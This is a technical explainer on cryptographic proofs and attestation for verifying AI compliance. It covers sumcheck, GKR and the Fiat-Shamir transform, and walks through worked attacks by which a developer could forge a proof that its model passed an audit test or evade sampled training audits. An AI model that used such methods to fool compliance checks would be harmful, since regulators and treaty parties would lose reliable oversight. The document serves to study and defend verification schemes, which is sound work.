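Several remedies for physical attacks depend on digital signatures. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain networks now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only listed processors. Intel has published a method for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity, so reports made with a stolen key no longer match the operator's current statement. In AI verification, an inspector or neutral body would have to sign the statement instead, because the operator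 is the one under suspicion.

A signature break would let a cheater forge the statement about who controls the processor or imitate a processor on the approved list. The objection is right about which attacks a cheater would probably use now, but wrong to treat the two risks as separate. A verifier that uses signed statements to solve the physical problem would depend more on signatures. Buying chips from two manufacturers would help against a flaw in one company's design, but not against a break in an algorithm that both use.

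The failures compare as follows.

| Failure | Machines at risk | What could reveal it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable algorithm in AMD's microcode check | Several generations of AMD processors | An attestation report that lacks the update | Software update |
| Physical attack on memory | Servers the attacker can reach, or more if the verifier ignores identities | Seals, cameras or staff | Physical security now, redesigned processors later |
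| Firmware flaw | Affected models under the attacker's control | An outdated version in the report, unless the attacker has the root seed | Firmware update, or withdrawal of the model if its seeds can leak |
| Break of the signature algorithm | Every device that uses the algorithm | Evidence from outside attestation, such as power readings | New algorithm and new keys |

Replacing the keys after a signature break is hard because a chip would normally prove that a new key was its own by signing it with the old one. After the break, an impostor could forge that signature on a different key, and the verifier could not tell from the signatures which key was the chip's.

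## How does a compliance proof work without a live verifier?

A compliance proof is a cryptographic proof that a model, training run or evaluation met a stated rule. Unlike remote attestation, it does not require the verifier to trust a chip or its owner, but the mathematics of the proof has to hold. The prover writes the rule as a long list of equations about its secret weights, then answers random challenges to show that the equations all hold. In most systems, the prover computes those challenges with a hash function, so no live verifier is needed to send them.

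### From a test score to an arithmetic circuit

Suppose a developer must show that the model with commitment c answered at least 15 of 20 multiple-choice questions correctly. The questions, the answer key, the passing mark and c are public, but the weights are secret. The developer first translates the claim into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a prime p, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p.

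1. The developer rounds the weights to whole numbers. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95.
2. It writes out the model's calculation for each question. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which already consists of additions and multiplications. For other functions, such as exponentials, the circuit refers to a public table, and the prover shows that every input and output it used appears there as a pair.
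3. It adds 1 to the score for each answer that matches the key.
4. It compares the score with the passing mark.

Numbers modulo p have no natural order, so the circuit cannot directly check that the score is at least the passing mark. Instead, the prover subtracts the passing mark from the score and writes the result as five binary digits, which can represent 0 to 31. The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b·(b − 1) = 0, so it must be 0 or 1, and that the digits represent the difference modulo p. With p = 101, a score of 17 gives 2, or 00010 in binary. A score of 13 gives −2, which is 99 modulo 101 and too large for five binary digits.

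Wrapping around can also help a cheater. If an intermediate result can exceed p, a false calculation may leave the same remainder as the true one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers make proofs faster. The result of a single step of a matrix multiplication can reach a quarter of that, so Solberg had to prove an upper limit for every intermediate result in the model.

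A developer that knew the test text in advance could train its model to score well on it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by fixing the order of events. The auditor names the measure and the range of acceptable scores, and the developer commits to its weights and the circuit. The auditor chooses the test text only after that commitment. The developer then runs the committed model on the text and proves the score. Liang and colleagues caution that such a proof is evidence about one stated property of a model, not a broader guarantee of its safety.

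### What can current systems prove?

Researchers have built proof systems for inference (a model's response to one input), evaluation and training. Solberg's system, Sable, proves that an open model produced a given reply. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic released in the same month, November 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the performance of zkLLM, an inference system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues list the resources that several systems for training, including Kaizen, require. The table gives text lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

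| System | What it proves | Model parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | A reply, with a prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens in total | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | The next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| zkLLM | One inference | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
| zkLLMPoT | The score on a test text of 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MiB |
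| Kaizen | One step of training | 10 million | 882 seconds | 1.6 MB |

Proofs of inference have become much faster to produce. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. Proofs for small models are also faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports 14 seconds on a laptop for a language model with 250,000 parameters, compared with 237 seconds for an earlier system called ezkl. Proof systems now handle a wider range of models too. *ZKTorch* (2025) covered every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices, using a single server.

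Generating a proof still takes far longer than the computation it covers. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text. This may be affordable for an audit. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so a test with 1,000 prompts of that length would cost about $64, keep one GPU busy for 26 hours, and produce 141 gigabytes of proofs.

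Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. That rules Sable out for a developer with a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, and its model is twelve times as large as Sable's, although it uses only 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for any one token. FlashProve's protocol has been proved sound in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but the programs that implement it have only been tested.

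The evaluation figures are the least certain. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of a language model separately, on artificial inputs, and added up the results. They estimated 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model this way. They have not reported a complete proof of a real test score.

The circuit also describes a slightly different model from the one most developers deploy. Ordinary AI chips compute with floating-point numbers, and their rounding depends on the hardware and on how the work is scheduled. Proof systems replace the model with a whole-number version in which every step is exact. In Solberg's tests on a standard text, the whole-number version's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. A regulator could require developers to deploy the whole-number version, since otherwise they would certify one model and deploy a slightly different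 one. Solberg's software runs the whole-number version at about normal speed for a single user, and at 79 per cent of normal speed for 32 users at once.

Song's alternative keeps the original floating-point model and proves only a random sample of its calculations, within a tolerance for rounding. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly proves randomly chosen layers of a model with 70 billion parameters, though its results for that model come from a single run. Sampling reduces the amount of computation to prove but weakens the guarantee, because a small number of false calculations can escape the sample. Under Song's default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still have its proof accepted. Those settings are strict enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which is Song's purpose, but a regulator who cares about a few crucial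 answers would need stricter ones.

Proofs of training lag far behind. Training repeats a longer calculation many thousands of times, and each step depends on the one before. At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take 2.8 years for an image-recognition network about 40,000 times smaller than FlashProve's model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites a faster system, zkDL, which takes tens of seconds for a network of similar size, but that is still very slow for training a large language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would let regulators get more use out of one slow proof. The developer proves once that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights, and auditors can later ask for further proofs about the data or the weights.

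Shavit's 2023 judgement that proofs were too inefficient for the largest training runs therefore still holds. A compliance proof could soon show how a large model performs on a test, but a treaty that limits how developers train their models would need evidence other than a proof.

### The sumcheck protocol

A circuit for a large model has too many gates for the verifier to check one by one. Many proof systems, including Sable and zkLLMPoT, rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. The protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a huge number of terms while computing almost none of them.

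Take the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values when x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1 | 4 | 6 |

The prover claims that these four values add up to 16. An honest run has two rounds and a final check:

1. The prover adds up the values over x₂ but leaves x₁ as an unknown X. It sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 6.
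2. The verifier checks that this line agrees with the claim. At X = 0 it gives 6 and at X = 1 it gives 10, which add up to 16. The verifier then picks a random challenge, 5, and computes 4·5 + 6 = 26. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 8 + 10Y.
4. The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26, picks another random challenge, 7, and computes 8 + 10·7 = 78.
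5. The verifier works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 70 + 3 = 78 for itself. The values match, so it accepts.

The verifier evaluated g once instead of four times. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds and one evaluation of g.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 17. The line 4X + 6 would fail the first check, so the prover must send another, such as 5X + 6. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can continue honestly and the lie goes undetected. Any other challenge leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, which the verifier's own evaluation of g exposes in the end. A false claim therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 2 per cent over the two rounds.

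If the prover sends polynomials of degree d instead of lines, two different polynomials can meet in up to d points, so the probability that they meet at the chosen challenge is at most d divided by the number of possible challenges. Real systems choose challenges from a much larger set. Sable's has about 2^124 elements.

### From one sum to a whole model

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to check a whole circuit with repeated sumchecks. Their protocol, GKR, arranges the gates in layers, with the output as layer 0 and the inputs as the last layer. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the next layer toward the inputs.

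The protocol describes the values in layer i with a polynomial V_i. Every gate has a label made of zeros and ones, and V_i gives the gate's value at that label, just as g gives 3, 3, 4 and 6 at the four combinations in the example. Because V_i is a polynomial, the verifier can also ask for its value at a random point z that is not the label of any gate. That value is a sum over all pairs of gates b and c in the next layer:

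V_i(z) = Σ [ add_i(z, b, c) · (V_(i+1)(b) + V_(i+1)(c)) + mul_i(z, b, c) · V_(i+1)(b) · V_(i+1)(c) ]

The polynomials add_i and mul_i describe the wiring. When z is the label of a gate, add_i is 1 if that gate adds the outputs of b and c, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial mul_i does the same for multiplication. The verifier knows the circuit, so it knows both.

The protocol then works backwards through the circuit:

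1. The prover states the output, and the verifier picks a random point z and computes V₀(z) from it.
2. The two run a sumcheck on the formula above. At the end, the verifier needs the values of V₁ at two random points. It can't compute them, so the prover states them.
3. With another random challenge, the verifier combines the two statements into one statement about V₁ at a single point.
4. They repeat the procedure for each layer until they reach the inputs.

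For a layer of about a million gates, b and c have 20 binary digits each, so the sumcheck takes 40 rounds. The polynomials have degree 2, so if the challenges come from a set as large as Sable's, a false statement has at most 80 chances in 2^124 of passing the layer's sumcheck. Over 1,000 layers, a cheating prover's total chance of success is still below one in 2^100.

At the input layer, the verifier can compute the contribution of the test questions because they are public. For the secret weights, it relies on the developer's commitment. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes the usual combination of GKR with a polynomial commitment. The commitment lets the prover fix a polynomial in advance and later prove its value at one point. The verifier asks for the value at the random point where the last sumcheck ended. This ties the test score to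 the model with commitment c, provided that the commitment's own security assumptions hold.

Liang and colleagues apply the same pattern to blocks of the language model, which are larger than single gates. The proof starts from the score, and each step turns a claim about one block into a claim about the block before it and a claim about the weights in between. The auditor checks that the claims link up.

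### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

In all these protocols, the prover has to send each polynomial before it learns the next challenge. A prover that already knew the first challenge in the example would be 0 could send 5X + 6 and pass the check with a false claim of 17. The exchange therefore convinces only the party that chose the challenges. If a French regulator ran the protocol with a US company and published a record of it, Chinese officials could suspect that the two had agreed on the challenges beforehand.

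Every party to a treaty would have to run its own interactive session with the developer, which can be slow. Liang and colleagues list an interactive system that took 100 hours to prove that the training of a 41,000-parameter model protected privacy, with the auditor online throughout. Fifty governments would need 5,000 hours in total to check even that tiny model.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way around this in 1986. In the Fiat-Shamir transform, each challenge is the hash of everything the prover has sent so far. For the sumcheck example, with a hash function H whose output is reduced modulo 101:

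- r₁ = H(g, 16, 4X + 6)
- r₂ = H(g, 16, 4X + 6, g(r₁, Y))

In a full compliance proof, the first hash also covers the circuit, the test questions and the commitment to the weights. The prover computes the challenges itself, answers them, and publishes all its messages as a single file. The verifier recomputes the hashes and makes the same checks as before. A prover can change its message to avoid a challenge, but that changes the hash and so produces a different challenge.

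Everyone can then check the same proof. A treaty body could publish it, and member states, journalists, and governments that joined the treaty ten years later could all verify it with their own software. No one has to trust another party's choice of challenges. Balan and colleagues recommend such proofs where there may be many verifiers, and suggest that regulators could use cryptographic proofs to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act. They also noted in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs had no widely adopted standard, so governments would first have to agree on a format.

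The auditor still has to choose the test after the developer commits to its weights. Anyone who checks the proof later needs evidence of that order, such as a timestamp showing that the developer made the commitment before the auditor published the test.

### What does the random oracle model guarantee?

With a live verifier, a cheating prover gets one attempt. After the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover can try different messages in private until one hashes to a challenge that lets it cheat. In the example, each try has a 1 in 101 chance of success, so cheating would take about 100 tries on average.

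Cryptographers assess this risk in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function. Anyone can look up its output for any input but can't predict it beforehand. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern used this model to prove the transform secure for protocols with a few rounds, and later researchers extended the result to longer ones such as GKR. Roughly, a prover that computes Q hashes can get a false claim accepted with probability at most Q·ε, where ε is the largest chance that a false claim survives any one round.

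For Sable, Solberg calculates that ε is about 2^−103. Thirty of those 103 bits come from a puzzle that the prover has to solve for each attempt at one stage of the proof. Solving the puzzle takes about a billion hashes. A cheater that computed 2^64 hashes would have about one chance in 550 billion of succeeding.

The guarantee covers every attack that treats the hash function as a black box. But a real hash function is a short public program, which a cheater can study or include in other programs. A truly random function has no short description, so the security proof in the random oracle model does not cover attacks that use the function's code.

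Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that this difference can make a scheme insecure. In simplified form, they took a secure signature scheme and added one rule: if the message is a program that correctly predicts its own hash, the signer reveals the private key. With a random function, nobody can write such a program except by extraordinary luck. With any real hash function, an attacker can submit the hash function's own code as the message and get the key. The scheme is therefore secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function.

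In 2003, Goldwasser and Kalai found the same problem in the Fiat-Shamir transform. They built interactive protocols that are sound with a live verifier but let a cheater prove false statements after the transform, whichever hash function replaces the verifier. Boaz Barak had given an example in 2001. In outline, his protocol also accepts a prover who has committed to a short program that predicts the verifier's next challenge. Nobody can predict a live verifier's random choice, but after the transform the hash function computes the challenge, so a cheater can commit to that function's program.

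Most cryptographers kept trusting the transform in practice because nobody would put such a rule into a protocol for real use. But a general proof system accepts almost any circuit, including one that contains the program for the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues exploited this in 2025 to attack a standard proof system based on GKR. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer under inspection compiles the circuit.

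## How can the Fiat-Shamir transform yield proofs of false statements?

The Fiat-Shamir transform is safe only if the prover must choose each message before it can know the challenge that tests it. Attackers have got around this by exploiting software that leaves values out of the hash, by trying many messages until one produces a convenient challenge, and by building a circuit that computes the hash.

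### A false sumcheck that passes

In the sumcheck example, the four values of g add up to 16 modulo 101, and the honest prover's first message is the line 4X + 6. Suppose a cheating prover wants to claim 17 and knows that the first challenge will be 5. It needs a line a + bX that meets two conditions:

- The values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the false claim, so 2a + b = 17.
- The value at X = 5 matches the honest line's value, so a + 5b = 26.

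Modulo 101, the solution is a = 29 and b = 60, so the prover sends 29 + 60X. The verifier adds its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 29 and 89, to get 118. This is 17 modulo 101, so the first check passes. At the challenge X = 5, the polynomial equals 329, which is 26 modulo 101. The prover then has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26. Because this is true, it can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts the false sum.

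A prover needs to predict only one challenge to prove a false statement. If it could predict only the second challenge, it would carry its false claim through the first round and correct it in the second.

With complete hashing, the first challenge is H(g, 17, 29 + 60X), which is probably not 5. Choosing a new line to suit that challenge would change the challenge again.

### Values left out of the hash

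If a programmer forgets to hash the line, the first challenge is H(g, 17). The prover can compute it before choosing a line and then solve the two equations above.

Leaving the claimed sum out of the hash can also let a prover pass off a false sum. To save space, many programs send only one of the line's two coefficients, and the verifier works out the other from the claimed sum. Suppose the prover sends the constant term 7, and the software computes the challenge as H(g, 7). If the result is 5, the prover solves 7 + (S − 14)·5 = 26 modulo 101 for the sum S and gets 38. The prover then claims a sum of 38, the verifier reconstructs the line as 7 + 24X, and every check passes.

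Cryptographers call the transform strong if the hash covers the whole public statement and weak if it omits any part. Vac's *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* illustrates the weak version with Schnorr's protocol, which proves that someone knows the private key x behind a public key γ = g^x. The prover sends a value α, hashes it to get a challenge c, and answers with a number z such that g^z = α·γ^c. If the hash omits γ, a forger can pick α and z at random, compute c, and then solve for γ. The resulting proof passes verification even though the forger does not know the private key.

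In 2012, David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi showed that this mistake could let malicious participants tamper with the result of an election in Helios, an online voting system. Ten years later, Jim Miller of the security firm Trail of Bits found it in software for three proof systems and named it Frozen Heart. The affected libraries included SnarkJS and gnark, which both implement PLONK, a popular compact proof system. A forger could fill most of a PLONK proof with arbitrary values, compute the challenges, and then solve for a public input that made the final equation balance. This required at least one public input that could look random without arousing suspicion.

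In a 2023 survey of open-source software, Quang Dao, Miller and two colleagues found 36 implementations with incomplete hashing, covering 12 proof systems. One of the flaws could have let an attacker create unlimited money on a blockchain platform.

A verifier that hashes the whole public statement can still accept proofs of false statements if it leaves one of the prover's messages out of the hash. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes such a flaw, found in September 2023 during an audit of a PLONK verifier for the blockchain network Linea. The verifier had to check two short proofs, W₁ and W₂, about the values of committed polynomials. To save time, it multiplied the second check by a random number u and added the two together. If the prover had to fix W₁ and W₂ before learning u, errors in the two checks would almost never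 cancel. But the software computed u without hashing either W₁ or W₂. A forger could therefore compute u first, then solve two linear equations to find a W₁ and W₂ that would make the proof pass for any public input. The flaw was in gnark, whose maintainers issued a security advisory and a fix in October 2023.

*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports similar mistakes in six more systems. Most are zkVMs, which prove that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. OtterSec showed that a forger could use the flaws to "prove" false mathematical statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample.

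| System | What the hash left out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | The sums claimed at the start of its sumchecks | October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's total in a consistency check | October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's inputs, outputs, and starting and final states | October 2025 |
| Binius64 | The public inputs and outputs | December 2025 |
| Expander | The public inputs | January 2026 |
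| Ceno | Totals for memory reads, memory writes and table lookups | March 2026 |

Two of these systems are closely linked to proofs about AI. Jolt Atlas, which can prove a small language model's output on a laptop, extends Jolt. Polyhedra, the company behind Expander, has also released a compiler that turns AI models into circuits for Expander.

Each fix took one or two lines of code. OtterSec attributes the repeated mistakes partly to academic papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In modular software, each team may also assume that another has hashed a value. Developers are also under pressure to save computing time by hashing less. Ordinary tests run an honest prover, so they do not reveal these mistakes.

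Software can reduce the risk by automatically hashing every value it reads from the proof. However, programs often receive the public inputs separately, so this can leave them out of the hash. Binius64 was designed around automatic hashing but did not hash its public inputs.

If the software for a compliance proof left the commitment to the weights out of the hash, the developer might be able to forge a proof and then solve for a commitment that fits it. The developer would not know any weights that match this commitment, so a later request to open it would expose the fraud. An auditor who had recorded the commitment before choosing the test would also notice that it had changed. Neither precaution would stop the Last Challenge Attack, which works even if an auditor has fixed every public value in advance.

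Incomplete hashing is an implementation bug, so the parties can fix it without replacing the hash function or the proof system. But the fix changes the challenges, so honest proofs made for the faulty software will fail the corrected check. Developers would have to generate those proofs again, which they can do only if they kept the weights and other secret inputs.

### Repeated attempts

Even if the software hashes everything, a prover can change its message and try again in private. Proof systems account for this by making each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed, although Green notes on Cryptography Engineering that not every system does this correctly.

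An audit that uses a hash to choose its samples could be much easier to cheat. Suppose a developer commits to a training transcript by submitting a Merkle root, and the hash of that root determines which segments an inspector will rerun. Nobody has to choose the sample, and anyone can check it later, but the developer can also compute it before submitting the root. If the sample includes a falsified segment, the developer can change something harmless, such as the random string in the commitment, and compute a new root, which produces a new sample.

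This calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published audit scheme. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspector checks k of them, the sample misses every falsified segment with probability (1 − f)^k. With 10 per cent of segments falsified and 100 checked, this is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 37,650. A live inspector who chose the sample after receiving the commitment would almost certainly catch the developer. If the hash determines the sample, the developer can try new commitments until one passes, which takes about 37,650 attempts on average. An ordinary computer can make that many in less than a second.

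| Segments falsified | Average attempts to escape 100 checks | Checks needed to reduce the chance per attempt to 2^−128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 8,828 |
| 5% | 169 | 1,730 |
| 10% | 37,650 | 843 |

The table assumes that the run has many more segments than the inspector checks. If 10 per cent of segments are falsified, each attempt would still have about a 2^−64 chance of passing even 421 checks. A company that trains large models could make the roughly 2^64 attempts needed to succeed.

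Dividing the audit into stages makes cheating easier still. Suppose the developer submits a commitment each month for ten months, and each month's hash selects ten segments from that month. The inspector still checks 100 segments, but the developer can retry each month separately. Each month takes about 2.9 attempts, so all ten take about 29 instead of 37,650.

Network taps would have the same problem if their challenges came from a hash of the prover's own records. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, both sides contribute to the random numbers behind the 3,200 challenges. If a hash replaced those numbers, a prover that misreported 0.1 per cent of its records would escape detection after about 25 attempts.

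A designer could require the developer to solve a puzzle for each attempt, as Sable does. With Sable's puzzle, escaping 100 checks would take about 40 trillion hashes, which a single modern graphics card could compute within hours. The puzzle can therefore supplement a large sample but can't replace one. Using a live inspector avoids the problem altogether.

### A circuit that predicts its own challenge

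Khovratovich and colleagues showed at CRYPTO 2025 that a prover can cheat on the first attempt even when the software hashes everything correctly. They attacked the usual combination of GKR with a polynomial commitment.

In this protocol, the verifier stores a short fingerprint of the circuit, called a digest. The prover makes a commitment α to a secret input w and claims the circuit's output is y\*. The first challenge is r = h(digest, y\*, α), where h is the hash function. If there is a public input, the hash covers that too.

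To predict r, a circuit needs its own digest. The prover cannot write the digest into the circuit, because that would change the circuit and therefore the digest. Khovratovich and colleagues solved this by supplying the digest as the secret input. Their circuit does the following:

1. It reads w and treats it as a circuit digest.
2. It computes α, the commitment to w.
3. It computes γ = h(w, (0, 0), α).
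4. It outputs the two numbers γ and γ − 1.

The outputs always differ by 1, so they cannot both be 0. The cheating prover claims that some secret input makes the circuit output (0, 0). The prover uses the circuit's real digest as w, so γ equals the verifier's challenge r.

GKR represents two outputs by a line that takes the first value at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. The real outputs give the line γ − X, while the claimed outputs, both 0, give a line that is 0 everywhere. The protocol tests the claim only at X = r, where both lines are 0 because γ = r. For example, if the hash gives 5, the circuit outputs 5 and 4, and the line 5 − X is 0 at X = 5. The prover then only has to prove a true claim and can follow the protocol honestly, so the verifier always accepts the false proof.

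The first theorem in the paper gives the number of layers the attack's circuit needs. Suppose a circuit with d_h layers can compute the hash function and another with d_comm layers can compute the commitment. If the proof system accepts circuits with d_h + d_comm layers plus a small constant, it is not adaptively sound. Adaptive soundness means that a cheater cannot feasibly prove a false statement, even if the cheater chooses the statement, including the circuit, after seeing the hash function and the commitment scheme.

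This mathematical break of the proof system does not exploit any weakness in the hash function. The theorem applies to any hash function the circuit can compute, so replacing SHA-256 with a stronger one would not help.

The attack also depends on the prover committing to its secret input but not to the values the circuit computes along the way, a feature that makes GKR efficient. If the prover also had to commit to γ, the challenge would depend on that commitment, and γ could no longer simply equal the challenge.

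### Two circuits with the same function

The circuit that outputs γ and γ − 1 has no practical use, so an auditor might notice it. The second theorem covers circuits that do useful work. For any circuit C of suitable depth, any public input x\* and any desired output y\*, Khovratovich and colleagues construct a circuit C\* that gives the same output as C on every input, but they can still produce an accepted proof that C\* outputs y\* on x\*, even when it does not.

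The construction adds a final step that chooses between two values:

F(a, b, c, d) = (a − b)·(c − d) + d

F(a, b, c, d) equals c if a − b = 1 and d if a = b. The new circuit computes the correct output y of C and a number γ, then outputs F(γ, γ − 1, y, y\*). Since γ and γ − 1 always differ by 1, the output is y whatever the value of γ, so testing the circuit on sample inputs would not distinguish it from C.

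The cheating prover starts its proof as if the inputs to F were (0, 0, y, y\*), which would give the output y\*. Partway through, the protocol reduces the claim about the output to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the inputs to F. The polynomials for the false and real inputs differ, but they agree at any point whose first coordinate is γ. The circuit computes γ by simulating this part of the protocol, including its hashes, so γ equals the first coordinate of the point the protocol uses. The reduced claim is therefore true, and the prover can finish the proof honestly.

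A proof system might therefore be sound for the circuit C but not for C\*, even though both compute the same function, so a regulator cannot conclude from a circuit's test results that proofs about it are sound.

### Can a regulator solve the problem by fixing the circuit?

Both attacks are adaptive, because the cheater designs the circuit around a known hash function and commitment scheme. A regulator could instead choose the circuit in advance. That defense would rely on non-adaptive soundness, which protects only statements chosen independently of the hash function and commitment scheme.

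Khovratovich and colleagues sketch two attacks on circuits fixed in this way. One uses a circuit that simulates a general-purpose computer and takes its program as the secret input. The prover supplies a program that reproduces its own code, computes the commitment to that code and predicts the challenge. The attack works against any hash function and commitment scheme that run in polynomial time, but the circuit has to be very deep.

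The other attack uses a circuit that evaluates a second circuit, which the prover supplies as part of its secret input. This attack is more practical but assumes that the commitment scheme is additively homomorphic, meaning commitments to two pieces of data add up to a commitment to the whole. Many schemes based on elliptic curves have this property. With such a scheme, the prover can commit to the supplied circuit separately and give that circuit the commitment as data. According to the paper, a similar attack works on hash-based schemes that commit to the pieces under separate Merkle roots.

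The paper gives only proof sketches for the two attacks on fixed circuits, so these are less certain than the two adaptive attacks. They suggest that a fixed circuit is risky if it can run arbitrary programs, but they do not show that every fixed circuit is unsafe.

### Replies and proposed repairs

Security experts disagree about how much the result matters in practice. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls it exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to real-world attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. Green is more worried, because the circuits in deployed systems often need to contain the hash function. In a recursive proof, the prover shows that it has checked an earlier proof, which lets it compress many proofs into one. Checking a Fiat-Shamir proof involves computing hashes, so the circuit for a recursive proof must compute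 them too.

Schneier's objection is strongest when an honest party writes the circuit, because nobody would add these steps by accident. But a cheating prover who writes the circuit would add them deliberately, which weakens the objection in that case.

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest accepting only circuits too shallow to compute the hash function, or making the hash function deeper. They do not know whether this would be secure. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call such restrictions highly impractical, because designers make hash functions small and fast while proof systems have to handle large circuits.

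Arnon and Yogev propose changing how the prover computes the challenge. The prover hashes its message to get a puzzle, solves the puzzle, and then hashes the message together with the solution. The puzzle must take more work than the whole circuit can do, so that the circuit cannot predict the challenge. The verifier only checks the solution, which is fast. Anyone who does much less than the required work has only a negligible chance of solving their puzzle. A puzzle like Bitcoin's would be unsuitable because one lucky guess can solve it.

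For a large AI model, solving such a puzzle would take more computation than running the model. This might still be practical, since generating the proof already takes far longer than running the model. However, Arnon and Yogev prove security only for protocols with three messages, while GKR has many more. Their proof also uses an idealised model in which the circuit can query a random oracle but has no access to the code of a real hash function. They explain how their method blocks the known attack on GKR but leave a full analysis of longer protocols for future work.

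Committing to all the intermediate values is not a complete solution either. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to proof systems that generate their equations by running a program. If the hash covers only the program, a cheater can write a program that predicts the challenge and generates equations to suit it. The paper shows that variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable when the conversion from program to equations is expressive enough. Fenzi proposes computing the first challenge from the generated equations, so that changing an equation also changes the challenge, and proves that this makes the system as secure as the underlying protocol would be without the generating program.

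Dao and Grubbs had earlier shown, in *Spartan and Bulletproofs are simulation-extractable (for free!)*, that Spartan has a strong security property that rules out choosing the public input after making the proof. Their result is compatible with Fenzi's attack because the attack is on variants in which the prover controls the program that generates the statement.

Some systems already include defences. Polyhedra changed Expander in response to the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues, but the change did not prevent a separate mistake with public inputs, which OtterSec found later. Google's Longfellow combines GKR with a second proof system, Ligero. *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Longfellow takes adequate measures against the recent attacks. Two of the four reviewers helped design Ligero, so they were not complete outsiders.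 Their review covers the protocol's theory rather than its code.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the case for the transform's security. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the security of a common way to build compact proofs, but only in the random oracle model. *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model* (Guan and Yogev) avoids that model by combining a commitment scheme and an underlying proof with special properties. This result shows that the transform can be secure with a real hash function in some carefully designed protocols, but it does not establish the security of the GKR-based systems that researchers apply to AI.

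### Do these attacks reach compliance proofs?

Nobody has published a forged compliance proof that uses this kind of circuit. The risk is still worth taking seriously because the developer may write the circuit, choose the model, or both.

Suppose a developer's model answers 9 of 20 test questions correctly, and the passing mark is 15. The second theorem suggests that a developer who compiles the circuit could write one that computes every model's true score but also allows a proof that its model scored 17 to be accepted. An auditor who ran the circuit on other models would see correct scores. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to the circuit before the auditor chooses the test text. That may not prevent the attack, because the circuit receives the text as an input and could include it in the hashes it computes.

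Several steps in this argument are inferences. The developer would have to store the circuit's digest in its committed input, although a few unused weights could hold the 256 bits. The circuit would also need the commitment to the weights. Unless it could read that commitment as a public input, recomputing it for billions of weights would take far more computation than in the published example. Liang and colleagues' protocol also differs from the one that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked, and nobody has shown that the attack works against it.

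Compliance circuits may need to compute hashes for legitimate reasons. For example, a regulator may hold an earlier SHA-256 commitment to a model and want proof that the tested weights match it, which requires the circuit to hash the weights. Hashing the weights does not by itself make the proof forgeable, but it means an auditor could no longer reject a circuit simply because it contains the hash function used for the challenges. Using a different hash function for the challenges might not help, since a circuit large enough for an AI model could usually compute that one too.

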